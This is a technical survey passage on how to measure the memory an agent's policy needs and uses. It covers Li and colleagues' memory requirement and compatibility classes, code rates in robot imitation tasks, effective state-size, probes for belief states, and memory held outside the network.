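
The same example shows why even long sequences of actions can reveal less than the memory holds. With coin-toss inputs, the past contributes only half a bit to the next output, because a current input of 1 forces the output to 0 whatever the previous input was. Later outputs add no information about the past, since each input affects only its own output and the next. Yet the system has to store a full bit every time, because it must do so before the next input determines whether that bit matters.

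The ε-transducer has two drawbacks for trained policies. Like a machine learned with L\*, it covers every possible input sequence, including those that never occur in the policy's environment. It also describes only one side of an interaction in which actions change later observations. For such interactions, Barnett and Crutchfield propose coupling two transducers, one for the agent and one for its environment, so that each takes the other's output as its input.

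## Bits that must be carried for later decisions

A measure based on the current action does not count the two cues that the corridor agent carries through the blank steps. Li and colleagues define a measure that includes information held for later decisions. Their memory requirement at a given step is the fewest bits that memory must carry at that step for an agent to keep acting exactly like a given policy. They call that policy the expert because their robots learn by imitating it.

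Yu and colleagues, by contrast, define the best memory for a robot as the one with the most information about the current action. At the corridor's blank steps, an empty memory meets this definition as well as a full one. This is acceptable in their setup because memory is a function of the entire history, so a cue missing at one step can return at the next. A recurrent network can't recover a cue it has dropped unless the environment shows it again.

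### Which histories can share a code

Li and colleagues consider memories in the form of a discrete code. At each step, a fixed rule computes the new code from the old one, the last action and the new observation. The agent chooses its action from the observation and the new code. Nothing else may pass from one step to the next. The size of the memory is H(code | observation), so information the agent can get from its current observation does not count.

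For the current action alone, the code only has to separate behavioural classes, the groups of histories that share an observation and call for the same action probabilities. To find out what later actions need, Li and colleagues define compatibility, working backwards from the end of the episode:

- At the last step, two histories are compatible if they belong to the same behavioural class.
- At any earlier step, they are compatible if they belong to the same class and stay compatible after every action and next observation that can follow both.

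In the corridor, compatible histories form the same groups as in partition refinement: four from step 2 to junction one, and two from there to junction two. With fair, independent cues, this gives the following numbers of bits:

| Step | Needed for the current action | Memory requirement | Contained in the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cues visible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–4 (waiting) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
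| 5 (junction one) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6–8 (waiting) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 (junction two) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The agent must carry two bits until it reaches junction one. There it uses one cue and still has to hold the other, so it carries one bit to junction two. After junction two it doesn't need to carry any.

### When a cue will reappear

The definition compares two histories only on continuations that can follow both, which matters when the environment repeats a cue. Suppose a sign at step 8 shows the second cue again. Two histories at step 7 that differ in the second cue lead to different signs, so no next observation can follow both. The histories are therefore compatible and can share a code, and the agent can forget the second cue as soon as it has seen it. The agent then needs one bit for the first cue up to junction one, zero bits at steps 6 to 8, and one bit again at junction two, where the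 sign is out of sight.

Li and colleagues tested this on a small task with a repeated cue, where the agent needs to carry one bit before the first decision and none afterwards. They trained one memory to predict the expert's future actions without the observations in between. It carried 2.06 bits before the first decision and 1.29 after it, because it had to predict an action that depended on a cue that had not yet reappeared. A second memory, which received the intervening observations during training, carried 1.12 bits before the first decision and 0.08 after it. How well a memory predicts future actions is therefore a poor guide to what the agent has to carry, unless the prediction takes the coming observations into account.

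### Finding the exact minimum

Compatibility is transitive if, whenever *a* is compatible with *b* and *b* with *c*, *a* is also compatible with *c*. Where this holds at every step, as in the corridor, compatibility sorts the histories into classes. Li and colleagues prove that the memory requirement then equals the entropy of the class given the current observation. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any code that reproduces the expert exactly. Two histories with the same observation and the same code must be compatible, because any continuation that can follow both leads to the same later code and so to the same action probabilities.
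2. Transitivity puts all histories that share an observation and a code into one class. The observation and the code thus determine the class, so the code has at least as much entropy as the class, given the observation.
3. The class itself works as a code. The next class depends only on the old class, the action and the new observation, whichever history in the class actually occurred.

The third step also shows that a single code reaches the minimum at every step at once. The theorem assumes that the history determines the expert's action probabilities. It does not cover an expert with a private sensor, because no memory of the learner's observations could reproduce that expert's behavior.

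When compatibility is not transitive, there may be several ways to group histories. Suppose three equally likely histories, *a*, *b* and *c*, look the same and call for the same action now. A red light always follows *a* and *c*, and the expert then goes left after *a* and right after *c*. A blue light always follows *b*. The light distinguishes *b* from the other two, so *b* is compatible with each of them, but *a* and *c* are incompatible. The best code groups *b* with either *a* or *c* and takes 0.92 bits. Giving each history its own code would take 1.58 bits, and merging all three would make the agent go the wrong way after *a* or *c*.

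In general, finding the minimum requires searching all groupings in which every group is compatible and its successors stay together. The number of groupings grows very fast. A robot task with just 16 hidden values had more than ten million kinds of grouping per step. Pfleeger's NP-completeness result applies to minimising the number of states, and Li and colleagues leave open how hard it is to minimise bits.

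Li and colleagues could still settle some larger cases. Their signpost corridor resembles the two-cue corridor. The agent passes signs that spell out a hidden number, crosses a hall, turns at a junction, crosses a second hall and turns again. In one version, a current pushes the agent sideways, which breaks transitivity. An exact search hadn't finished after 25 minutes, but a simpler program merged compatible histories wherever it could and built a working code with 2 bits in the first hall and 1 in the second. For a lower bound, they treated the task as a colouring problem in which incompatible histories need different colours, and found that no colouring had less entropy than this code. The code therefore matches the lower bound, so the answer is exact for these corridors.

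### Measuring a trained policy

The amount of memory required depends on the expert and its environment, and a trained network may carry more or less than that. Li and colleagues build networks whose only memory is a code from a fixed list, usually of 16 entries, which limits storage to 4 bits. Training rewards the network for imitating the expert and slightly penalises a high code rate, which is the entropy of the code given the current observation.

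They first check sufficiency, because a network that forgets everything has an excellent code rate of zero. Writing Γ for the compatibility class, C for the code and O for the observation, the score is

S = 1 − H(Γ | C, O) / H(Γ | O)

The score is 1 if the code and the observation together determine the class, and 0 if the code adds nothing. In the robot task that the corridor is based on, a run passes if this score is above 0.9 at every waiting step and a similar score is above 0.9 at the first grasp and first placement steps. The exact threshold made little difference there. In one set of 160 runs, every run that passed scored 1.000 throughout the second wait, and the highest-scoring run that failed reached 0.37.

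Li and colleagues calculate the surplus, which is the code rate minus the memory requirement, only for runs that pass. If the code is exactly sufficient, the surplus equals H(C | Γ, O), the uncertainty about the code that remains once the class is known. A corridor network that also kept the wall colour would have a code rate of 3 bits during the first wait, and so a surplus of 1 bit.

#### Looking for other carriers

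The code rate measures the network's memory only if nothing else carries information from step to step. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by reading a quantised code out of networks that also kept an ordinary continuous hidden state (a GRU) between steps. In the robot task, the code had a rate of 1.06 bits, but the task required two. The theorem rules out such a low rate for a code that is the only carrier and reproduces the expert, so the missing information had to be in the unmeasured hidden state.

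One table in their paper lists the 1.06 bits under the period after the grasp, when only one bit is required, so that figure is uncertain, but the effect doesn't depend on it. In the signpost corridor, which requires two bits, the same kind of network had a code rate of about 1.5 bits. In a small test problem that also requires two bits, 20 of 24 such runs succeeded with rates between 0.9 and 1.9 bits. Koul and colleagues' quantised bottleneck avoids this problem because the hidden state itself has to pass through it.

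A robot can also store a cue in its own pose. As one policy carried an object towards one of two slots, the distance between the average hand positions for the two slots grew from 0.04 cm to 2.07 cm. The policy observes its hand position at the next step, so it could recover the slot from that position without holding it in the code. But a cue in the pose doesn't prove that the policy uses it. Another policy's hand positions differed by 5.7 cm, yet it chose the slot no better than chance.

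A third possibility is that the observations accidentally reveal the answer. Li and colleagues tested for this by adding a deliberate leak. During the second wait, they shifted the observed height of the object by up to 8 mm, depending on the correct slot. The success rate rose from 0.59 without the leak to 0.96 with the largest one. They had predicted that policies using the leak would show code rates below the requirement, since those policies no longer had to remember the slot. This sign of a leak appeared in only one of 96 runs, because the codes held other information instead.

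Li and colleagues then tried a different sign of a leak, which was a correct placement by a policy whose code lacked the slot. This test flagged 11 of 15 correct policies with a 2 mm leak but only 4 of 16 with an 8 mm leak, probably because the larger leak is so easy to see that the code can copy it. It flagged none of 166 correct policies trained on clean data without extra supervision. But they devised the test after seeing the results, and they recommend the more direct check of training a classifier to predict the cue from the observations alone.

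In the first recordings with camera images, every network placed the object correctly even though its code held zero bits during the second wait. This mismatch between code and behaviour exposed a mistake in the recordings, where the camera had captured each image one step late, so the images already showed the answer.

### Codes in worlds with many hidden values

Li and colleagues tested whether networks store information their actions don't need by increasing the number of possible hidden values while keeping the memory required for decisions fixed. In their weight task, a simulated robot arm learns which of up to 512 masses an object has. The mass affects how the arm moves but never what the expert decides to do. In the display task, a panel shows one of up to 512 numbers. The expert decides how to grasp the object based on which quarter of the range the number is in, and where to place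 it based on which half.

| Task | Hidden values | Memory requirement (bits) | Code rate (bits) | Sufficient runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, during the grasp | 4 to 512 | 0 | 0.00–0.10 | 48 of 48 |
| Display, first wait | 32, 128, 512 | 2 | 2.00–2.03 | 23 of 24 |
| Display, second wait | 32, 128, 512 | 1 | 1.06–1.23 | 23 of 24 |

The code rate barely changes as the number of possible hidden masses grows. With 64 codes and up to 32 masses, there were more than enough codes to give each mass its own, yet the rate was still at most 0.13 bits. The limit on the number of codes therefore doesn't explain the low rate, although 16 codes would have been too few to distinguish 512 masses. The penalty on the code rate doesn't explain most of it either, because the rate was only 0.10 bits with 512 masses and no penalty.

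By contrast, when networks also had to identify the hidden value, their code rate rose from 2.25 bits with four masses to 8.71 with 512, given long enough lists of codes. Most of these networks were also worse at the task, with a success rate of 0.19 for 512 masses. Success returned to between 0.90 and 0.97 when Li and colleagues gave identification a separate code, so the drop came from using one code for both purposes rather than from the extra bits themselves.

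The signpost corridor gave similar results, with more surplus bits. Every sufficient run carried between 2.00 and 2.07 bits in the first hall, whether the signs encoded 4, 16 or 64 possible numbers. After the first junction, runs with ordinary training kept 1.17 to 1.36 bits, although one bit was enough.

#### Two public benchmarks

Li and colleagues also used two tasks that other researchers had designed. In the memory chain, the agent sees one, two or three bits, waits up to 100 steps and then learns which bit it has to repeat. In the T-maze, it sees a cue at the start and has to turn accordingly at the end of a passage. Of 192 runs, 87 were sufficient, and in all 87 the code rate halfway through the wait equalled the requirement.

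The agreement is less impressive than it may seem, as Li and colleagues point out, because halfway through, the agent has seen nothing that varies between episodes except the bits it must remember. A sufficient code must contain all of those bits, and there is nothing else it could contain. The benchmarks do show how hard it is to learn to remember. None of the 32 runs that had to hold two or three bits for 100 steps was sufficient.

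Networks can also fail to forget. Once the agent knows which bit to repeat, it needs to carry about one bit, but the sufficient two-bit runs still carried 1.91 bits on average, and the three-bit runs carried 2.69. The question appears only at the final step, so the penalty on the code rate can reward forgetting only at that step.

### Learning what to keep

Training may fail to find a suitable code even when the memory requirement is low. When a cue matters only 20 steps later, storing it doesn't immediately help the network imitate the next action. In the two-decision robot task, Li and colleagues tried waits of 6, 10 and 20 steps, and versions with 16 and 32 hidden values. Without extra supervision, the best results in these five settings were 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 sufficient runs out of eight.

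They improved on this by training a second network, with access to the whole history, to forecast what the expert would do at later steps. They then trained the policy network to predict these forecasts from its code and the current observation, one randomly chosen later step at a time. With this future-behaviour supervision, 36 of 40 runs were sufficient, and their average code rates during the first wait were between 2.00 and 2.04 bits. Retesting on newly recorded demonstrations didn't change whether any of the 40 runs counted as sufficient. When the policy was instead trained to copy the internal state of a network with full history, only 3 of 40 runs were sufficient, presumably because a network that can look up a cue later doesn't have to keep it in its current state.

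The forecasts also lead the network to store more than it needs, so Li and colleagues phase them out during the last part of training. When they kept the forecasts in for the 20-step wait, the code rate in the second wait was 2.14 bits, although only one was needed. Almost none of the surplus was about the grasp cue, which the robot had already used. About half a bit was about the object's starting position, which affects how far the arm moves at each step and so helps to predict its exact movements. When Li and colleagues trained new networks with the object always in the same place, the surplus fell from 1.16 to 0.23 bits.

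Networks may also need more codes available while learning than they need to act. In a three-bit version of the display task, eight codes are enough in theory, but none of the 24 runs with eight codes was sufficient. With 16 codes, 15 runs were sufficient, and with 24 codes, 23 were. The sufficient runs still carried only about three bits. Similarly, when Lusena and colleagues searched for controllers in a maze, spare memory states made good policies easier to find.

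### How far the evidence reaches

The exact requirement can be calculated only for tasks small enough to enumerate, because someone has to list every hidden value, describe the expert's choices and turn continuous observations into symbols. In the robot tasks, the symbols record details such as the side of the grasp and the slot, but not the precise path of the arm. The object's starting position therefore counts as surplus, even though it affects the expert's exact movements. Exact control of the arm could need more than the two bits required for the symbolic task.

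Li and colleagues also base the requirement and most code rates on the histories that occur when the expert acts, but a trained policy can end up in other situations. In one task, the robot had to lift an object, judge its mass from how far the arm sagged, and later choose a grasp to suit that mass. All eight runs in one setting were sufficient on the expert's recordings, but when the policies acted by themselves, they chose the right grasp only 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their lifts were so inaccurate that the arm didn't sag as it had in training, so they couldn't reliably judge the mass. When the expert did the lifting and the policies took over afterwards, they chose correctly 99% of the time, which shows that the codes could hold the mass for long enough.

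The evidence is strongest for requirements of up to two bits. With three bits and future-behaviour supervision, 15 of 24 runs were sufficient on the expert's recordings, but the policies' success rate was between 0.15 and 0.28 when they acted. With four bits, none of eight runs was sufficient with 16 codes, and two of eight were sufficient with 64 codes. The work is a preprint from September 2026, and the same team ran the replications it reports.

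### Preserving low cost instead of a policy

The memory requirement applies to an agent that has to imitate the expert exactly. For a single decision, Li and colleagues can also calculate how much memory an imperfect copy needs, but for a whole sequence of decisions they have only a lower bound.

Fox and Tishby (2012), in *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs*, start from a limit on memory and look for the behaviour with the lowest expected cost. They study problems in which actions incur costs but don't change the world. With M for the memory state and O for the observation, they limit the information that passes from one memory state to the next,

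average over all steps of I(Mₜ₋₁; Mₜ | Oₜ) ≤ R

and they place similar limits on what enters from the senses and on the total. An agent with unlimited memory would keep its full belief, the probability of every possible state of the world given everything it has observed. With limited memory, it should keep whatever lowers the cost most.

The corridor shows how this differs from imitation. Keeping the first cue until junction one takes one bit at each of four steps, and keeping the second until junction two takes one bit at each of eight. Together they take 12 bits over nine steps, or 1.33 per step. If the limit is 1 bit per step, the agent can't keep both cues perfectly, and what it should keep depends on the penalty for each wrong turn. A perfect copy needs the same amount of memory whatever the penalties are, because it must get both turns right.

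Fox and Tishby give an algorithm that always finds the best update rule for the final step when the earlier rules are fixed. Choosing all the rules together is harder, because remembering something now helps only if later steps keep it, and later steps can keep only what the agent has already remembered. This full problem can therefore have many solutions that no small change improves, and their algorithm for solving it may settle on one that isn't the best.

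Approximate information states are another kind of summary for planning. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines them for problems where the agent knows what could happen but not how likely it is. For every history and action, the costs and next summaries that are possible given the summary must match those possible given the full history, to within a tolerance ε. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that planning with such summaries causes a limited loss in performance.

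Such a summary can contain more or less than a particular policy needs. A corridor policy that always turns left needs no memory, but an accurate information state must still keep both cues, because the reward for each turn depends on them. Conversely, a policy that reacts to the wall colour for no reason needs one bit that the information state can leave out.

A bound on the loss is useful only if it is small enough. Chen (2026), in *AURA*, tested one on a robot memory that occupies a constant 4,224 bytes and is updated only when an observation would change the next action. The bound, from Subramanian and colleagues, is

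loss in value ≤ 2(ε + γLδ) / (1 − γ)

Here ε and δ are prediction errors of the memory, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and L measures how sharply the value can change. The average ε was 0.0021, but the upper bound on the loss was 52.69. The values spanned a range of only 10, so no policy could have lost that much, and Chen calls the bound vacuous.

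## Information a network stores but does not act on

A network can reproduce a policy exactly and still store more information than the policy's memory requirement. For example, a corridor network that also keeps the wall colour stores three bits while it waits for junction one. Its later turns depend on only two of those bits, and each action reveals at most one.

Li and colleagues measured this extra storage in their weight task. Networks with a separate code for identifying the mass stored an extra 4.1 to 6.0 bits that were not needed for any decision, and still performed the task well.

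### How the measures bound one another

Four measures from the earlier sections form a chain. For a given policy at a given step,

information in the next action ≤ memory requirement ≤ code rate ≤ storage ceiling

Write A for the action, O for the current observation, Γ for the compatibility class, C for the code and K for the number of available codes. If compatibility is transitive, the chain is

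I(A; past | O) ≤ H(Γ | O) ≤ H(C | O) ≤ log₂ K

For a corridor network that has 16 codes and keeps both cues and the colour, the four values are 0, 2, 3 and 4 bits during the first wait, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits at junction one.

An action can reflect only what the memory carries, but the first two numbers in the chain must describe the same policy. A network that imitates an expert imperfectly might react to the wall colour when the expert doesn't, and its actions could then carry more information about the past than the expert needs to remember.

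The memory requirement is a lower limit on the code rate only if the network reproduces the policy exactly, only the code carries information between moves, and the code updates deterministically. With random updates, a code can carry less than the requirement. The earlier two-state controller, which switches state at random after one move in ten, stores at most one bit. But the four possible pairs of opening moves each lead to a different probability for the third move, and a deterministic code needs 1.99 bits to distinguish them.

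The code rate never exceeds the ceiling, but it is hard to define when the carrier is continuous. An ordinary recurrent network almost certainly reaches eight slightly different hidden states after the corridor's eight histories, so the entropy of its hidden state is three bits, even if the colour changes only the sixth decimal place. Nearly every network would count as storing its entire history, which makes this measure useless for comparing networks. Rounding the hidden state gives a more useful number, but it depends on how coarsely we round. If a network's only carrier is a discrete code, we don't have to choose how coarsely to round, because the network already rounds as part of its computation.

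A network's storage capacity can be far larger than the memory its policy uses. Koul and colleagues' Pong network has 32 recurrent units at 32-bit precision, so it can store at most 1,024 bits, whether or not it has been trained. That capacity allows about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ hidden states, while the smallest machine extracted from the network has three states, or at most 1.58 bits.

### Older measures of capacity

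Researchers began measuring how much recurrent networks can store long before they asked how much of it a policy uses. In 2001, Herbert Jaeger proposed a measure called short-term memory capacity. The network receives a new random number at every step. For each delay *k*, the experimenter finds the weighted sum of the network's units that best recovers the number from *k* steps ago, and records the squared correlation between the recovered number and the true one. The capacity is the sum of these squared correlations over all delays. If the inputs are independent, it can't exceed the number of units. A network with 50 units could therefore, at best, recover the last 50 inputs perfectly, or the last 100 with a squared correlation of 0.5 each.

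In a simpler test, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016, *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*) gave a network a single random list of 64 numbers and trained it to return the list some steps later. All the architectures they tried made errors with fewer than 64 units per layer and were nearly perfect with more, so a recurrent network can hold about one real number per unit.

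They also measured how much a network can store in its parameters. They paired random inputs with random yes-or-no labels, trained the network to memorise the pairs, and calculated the mutual information between its answers and the labels. A network that gets 90% of 10,000 labels right has stored about 5,310 bits. Across architectures and sizes, the networks stored three to six bits per parameter, with an average of about five. The parameters hold information from training, but they normally stay fixed while a trained policy acts, so they can't carry a cue from one step to the next.

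Collins and colleagues concluded that a network's ability to hold inputs rarely limits its performance. For a given number of parameters, a simple recurrent network has more units than one with gates (parts that control what the network keeps), so it can hold more numbers. If that mattered much, simple networks should have done better on tasks such as predicting the next character of a text, but the two kinds did about equally well.

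Theorists have also studied how quickly stored inputs fade. Dadwal, in *The Illusion of State*, analyses linear state-space models, which multiply their hidden state by a matrix at each step and add the new input. The trace of an input after *k* steps is proportional to

kᵐ⁻¹ρᵏ

where ρ is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue and *m* is the size of its dominant Jordan block, roughly the length of a chain in which each component of the state feeds the next. With ρ = 0.9 and m = 1, the trace falls to 12% after 20 steps. With m = 2, it grows for the first nine steps and is still at 70% of its peak after 20. In Dadwal's experiments, matrices with such chains improved recall but made the models worse at counting.

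### Effective state-size

All these results concern how much a network could store. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, try to measure how much of that capacity a trained model uses.

Many sequence models compute each output as a weighted sum of inputs. The weights form a matrix *T*, where row *i*, column *j* holds the weight of input *j* in output *i*. In a convolution the weights are fixed, while an attention model computes them from the input. To measure memory at step *i*, Parnichkun and colleagues take the block of *T* in rows *i* onwards and columns before *i*. This block maps past inputs to future outputs, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is the effective state-size.

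For example, if each output is the total of all inputs so far, every weight in the block is 1. The rows are all the same, so the rank is 1, and one stored number is enough to continue the total. If each output repeats the input from three steps ago, the rank is 3, because the model has to hold three inputs at once.

With fixed weights, the rank equals the smallest number of variables a linear recurrent model needs to produce the same outputs. When the weights depend on the input, the rank is only a lower bound, because a recurrent model of that size might need future inputs to set its weights.

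Rounding errors can make almost any matrix look as if it has full rank, so Parnichkun and colleagues work with singular values, which measure how strongly each independent direction in the past affects the future. They define two versions of the measure:

- Tolerance-ESS is the number of singular values above a chosen threshold.
- Entropy-ESS needs no threshold. It divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p, and is equal to exp(−Σ p ln p).

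If the singular values are 1, 1 and 0.01, tolerance-ESS is 2 at a threshold of 0.1 and 3 at a threshold of 0.001. Entropy-ESS is 2.06.

#### Recall, distillation and separators

The main tests used a recall task in which a model reads between 8 and 128 key-value pairs and must then return the value for a given key. Parnichkun and colleagues trained many models of four types, with different state sizes. Effective state-size per pair predicted accuracy much better than available state size per pair.

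During training, effective state-size and accuracy were uncorrelated in gated linear attention models with a state size of 128 and only 8 pairs to remember. With a state size of 8 and 128 pairs, the correlation was 0.9. This makes sense if effective state-size reflects memory use, since a model with plenty of room can learn an easy task without using more of its memory.

Models failed at recall in two ways, which Parnichkun and colleagues call state saturation and state collapse. In state saturation, the model's state was too small and the model used nearly all of it. In state collapse, the state was large enough, but the model never learned to use it. The storage ceiling would have revealed only the first problem.

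In another experiment, layers with a state size of 256 were compressed into layers with state sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 128. At all four sizes, the higher the effective state-size of the original layer, the worse the smaller layer reproduced it. Measuring a layer's effective state-size can therefore help an engineer predict how well it will compress.

Effective state-size can also change within a text. Parnichkun and colleagues gave the language model Falcon Mamba 7B a series of unrelated sentences, with a separator after each one. Effective state-size dropped at the separators, which suggests that the model discards much of the earlier context there.

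Among four models with a billion parameters each, trained under the same conditions, the one with softmax attention showed the strongest drops, visible from a threshold of 0.01. Gated linear attention, where the input controls how quickly the state fades, showed them from 0.1. When the state faded at a rate that didn't depend on the input, the drops appeared only at a threshold of 1, and when it didn't fade at all, there were none. The models' ability to recall word pairs from earlier in a text followed the same order, but with only four models, this is weak evidence that the drops cause better recall.

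#### Why a rank is neither states nor bits

Effective state-size counts dimensions, and a single dimension can take many values. The running total has a rank of 1, but after a hundred fair coin tosses, each worth 0 or 1, it has 101 possible values and an entropy of about 4.4 bits. If the tosses go on forever, tracking it requires infinitely many memory states, while its rank stays at 1.

The rank can also exceed the number of bits. A layer that outputs each input three steps later has a rank of 3. If the input is 0 or 1 and stays the same throughout an episode, the three stored numbers are identical and together hold one bit. With fixed weights, the rank is the same for all inputs, while the numbers of states and bits depend on which histories occur.

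The word "entropy" in entropy-ESS can mislead. The shares in its formula are the relative strengths of singular values, not frequencies of events, so the result doesn't measure information about the past in bits.

Another difference is that the rank describes a layer's outputs rather than a policy's actions. If a layer passed the wall colour on to all its later outputs, this would add to the layer's effective state-size even if the final layer ignored the colour.

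### Probing for beliefs about the world

To find out what a network stores, researchers train a probe, a separate model that predicts a specific feature, such as wall colour, from the network's hidden state. They often use probes to look for the network's belief about the state of the world.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied networks that learn to estimate the long-term value of each action. One task was a T-Maze in which a cue shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a 50-step corridor. The task has 102 states, one for each combination of 51 positions and two treasure locations. An optimal agent is in each state equally often, so its belief has an entropy of log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The estimated mutual information between hidden state and belief reached about 6.5 bits in the best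 networks.

An agent that recognises the crossroads needs to remember only one bit, the direction of the treasure. The other 5.67 bits encode the agent's position. The task therefore does not require 5 bits, even though no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

The networks may well also keep track of the agent's position because they use it to calculate values. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.98, so the treasure, worth 4 points when reached, is worth 3.8 from two steps away and 1.8 from forty. A network needs the position to estimate these values correctly, even though the policy doesn't need it in the corridor, where the best action is always to go forward.

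Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that were irrelevant to the task and drifted at random. During training, the hidden state came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. But with four irrelevant variables, it still held more about those than about the maze. Both trends continued long after the policy became optimal, so the amount of stored information changed while the agent's performance stayed the same.

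These estimates probably measure how easily information can be read out more than whether it is there. In the T-Maze, the history determines the belief, so if every history led to a different hidden state, the true mutual information would equal the belief's full entropy even in an untrained network, and training couldn't raise it. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a similar view from earlier research, that a probe's performance estimates accessible information.

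#### Beliefs in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for beliefs in small transformers that predict the next symbol in a sequence. A random process with three to five hidden states generated each sequence, so they could calculate the ideal belief after every input. They fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to these beliefs.

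For one process, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map recovered this fractal from 64-dimensional activity. When Shai and colleagues fitted the map on only 20% of the data, it still recovered the fractal on the other 80%. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

A second process resembles the corridor more closely. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and repeats. A predictor that knows its place in the cycle can't use the first bit to predict the second, but needs it to predict the third. Many of the 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between beliefs in the network closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched differences in the next prediction (R² = 0.31). The network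 was storing information that its next output didn't reveal, as a corridor network does during the blank steps.

In this second process, Shai and colleagues couldn't recover the beliefs from any single layer, only from all the layers together. They also cite a hand-built transformer for the same process that predicts perfectly, but its beliefs aren't linearly readable, so a linear probe can miss information that a network relies on. They state that they didn't directly test whether their networks use the beliefs to make updates.

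Later papers examine how transformers represent and compute beliefs. Ideal updating works one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer processes a sequence in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) uses the trained weights to work out how attention approximates the ideal update, and predicts the resulting attention patterns and geometry. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that some geometry should appear because contexts that lead to nearby beliefs must also lead to similar predictions.

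*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents. If the two sides of an interaction start out uncorrelated, the joint belief is always the product of two separate beliefs, so a network can store each one separately. With three states on one side and four on the other, this takes seven numbers instead of twelve. The trained transformers represented the beliefs separately. The same information can therefore take up different numbers of dimensions, which is another reason not to interpret a rank as a number of bits. *Beliefs in feedback* also hypothesizes that these representations affect what the network does.

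### When stored information counts as used

A successful probe is poor evidence that a network uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives several reasons. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with its target. A flexible enough probe may score well by fitting noise, even when the hidden state doesn't contain the information. And later layers may ignore information that is there.

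*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a test that Elazar and colleagues developed in 2021 to check whether a network uses a property it stores. The test removes the property from the network's internal activity and measures how the behaviour changes. To remove the wall colour, for example, one would find the direction in the hidden state that a linear probe uses to tell red from green, and set the hidden state's component along it to zero. One would repeat this with new probes until no linear probe could find the colour. Since any removal might do some damage, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control. They found no correlation between how well a probe can read a property and how much the task depends on it.

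The mismatch between what probes can read and what a network uses can go both ways. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects, replacing parts of their internal activity with activity from other images. In the middle layers, replacing the parts that represent objects changed the network's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

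There is still a case for counting stored information as memory even if it has no visible effect. Robot engineers sometimes want a policy to store more than it currently needs, because they can't tell in advance what will matter. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Without Curation*, first train a robot's memory to reconstruct past images, movements and joint positions, and to estimate how far the task has progressed. Only then do they train the memory and the policy together to choose actions. This raised success by 47.4% on a robot benchmark called RMBench, compared with the same policy without memory. Before the second stage, nothing in the memory affects any action, yet it would be odd to call the memory empty. (The result doesn't show that the finished policy uses everything it learned to reconstruct, since the second stage also changes the memory.)

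The argument for counting decodable information is strong if the question is what the network retains, such as whether it still holds a password. It is much weaker if the question is how much memory the policy's behaviour depends on, which is what "memory used" usually means. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that is merely present and information that enters later computations, and recommends changing the information to find out which kind it is.

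A sensible test of whether a policy uses stored information is to ask if changing that information would change the probability of any action after a history that can occur. Each of the two cues in the corridor passes this test until the agent has made the corresponding turn, but the wall colour never passes, even if a probe can read it easily.

Such a test can miss a cue's effect if it checks only the next action. If we change the second cue in a network's memory at step 3, the network still walks forward next, and the change doesn't affect its actions until step 9. An experimenter who checked only the next action would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the cue, and a measure based on single actions has the same flaw.

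An intervention may also push the hidden state into a region that never occurs in normal operation, in which case a change in behaviour may come from the damage and not from the missing cue. Unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the policy ignores the cue, either. If a network keeps two copies of the second cue and can read either one, erasing one copy won't affect the turn at junction two. The experimenter would have to erase both copies in the same run to detect that the policy depends on the cue.

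## Memory outside the network

An agent can lose a cue from its hidden state and still act on it later if a copy exists elsewhere, even outside the network. Suppose a chute runs from the entrance of the two-cue corridor to junction two. As the agent takes its first step, it drops a token into the chute so that the token lands on the left or right side of the junction, matching the second cue. The agent can't see the token until it reaches the junction.

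The network now has to carry only the first cue, and only as far as junction one:

| Bits needed just before | Network without token | Network with token | Token | Network and token together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steps 2 to 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| steps 6 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sending the token takes no memory because the agent sends it while the cue is still in view. After that, the network can forget the second cue, just as it could when a sign at step 8 repeated it. The compatibility rule of Li and colleagues applies in the same way whether the environment or the agent caused the cue to reappear.

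The network's behavioural memory capacity falls from four states to two. At junction two, the past adds no information about the turn beyond what is in the current observation, so Memory Lens would measure no memory use there. But the agent and the corridor together still retain both cues until junction one.

To recover the original count, we can treat the network and the token as a single controller and leave the token out of the observation. Two network states and two token positions make four combinations. More generally, suppose a network with *K* memory states uses an external memory with *E* possible contents, which change only through the agent's actions. Together they form a controller with K × E states. If they reproduce a policy that needs *C* states without outside help, then

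K × E ≥ C, or log₂ K + log₂ E ≥ log₂ C

External memory can therefore replace internal memory bit for bit, but it can't reduce the total.

The saving also depends on the token being reliable. If the token is missing in one run out of a hundred and the agent must still turn correctly, histories with different second cues can lead to the same observation, an empty junction two, but require different turns. The network must then carry both cues, so its memory requirement before junction one returns to two bits, even though its copy of the second cue matters in only 1% of runs.

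### Learning to set a bit

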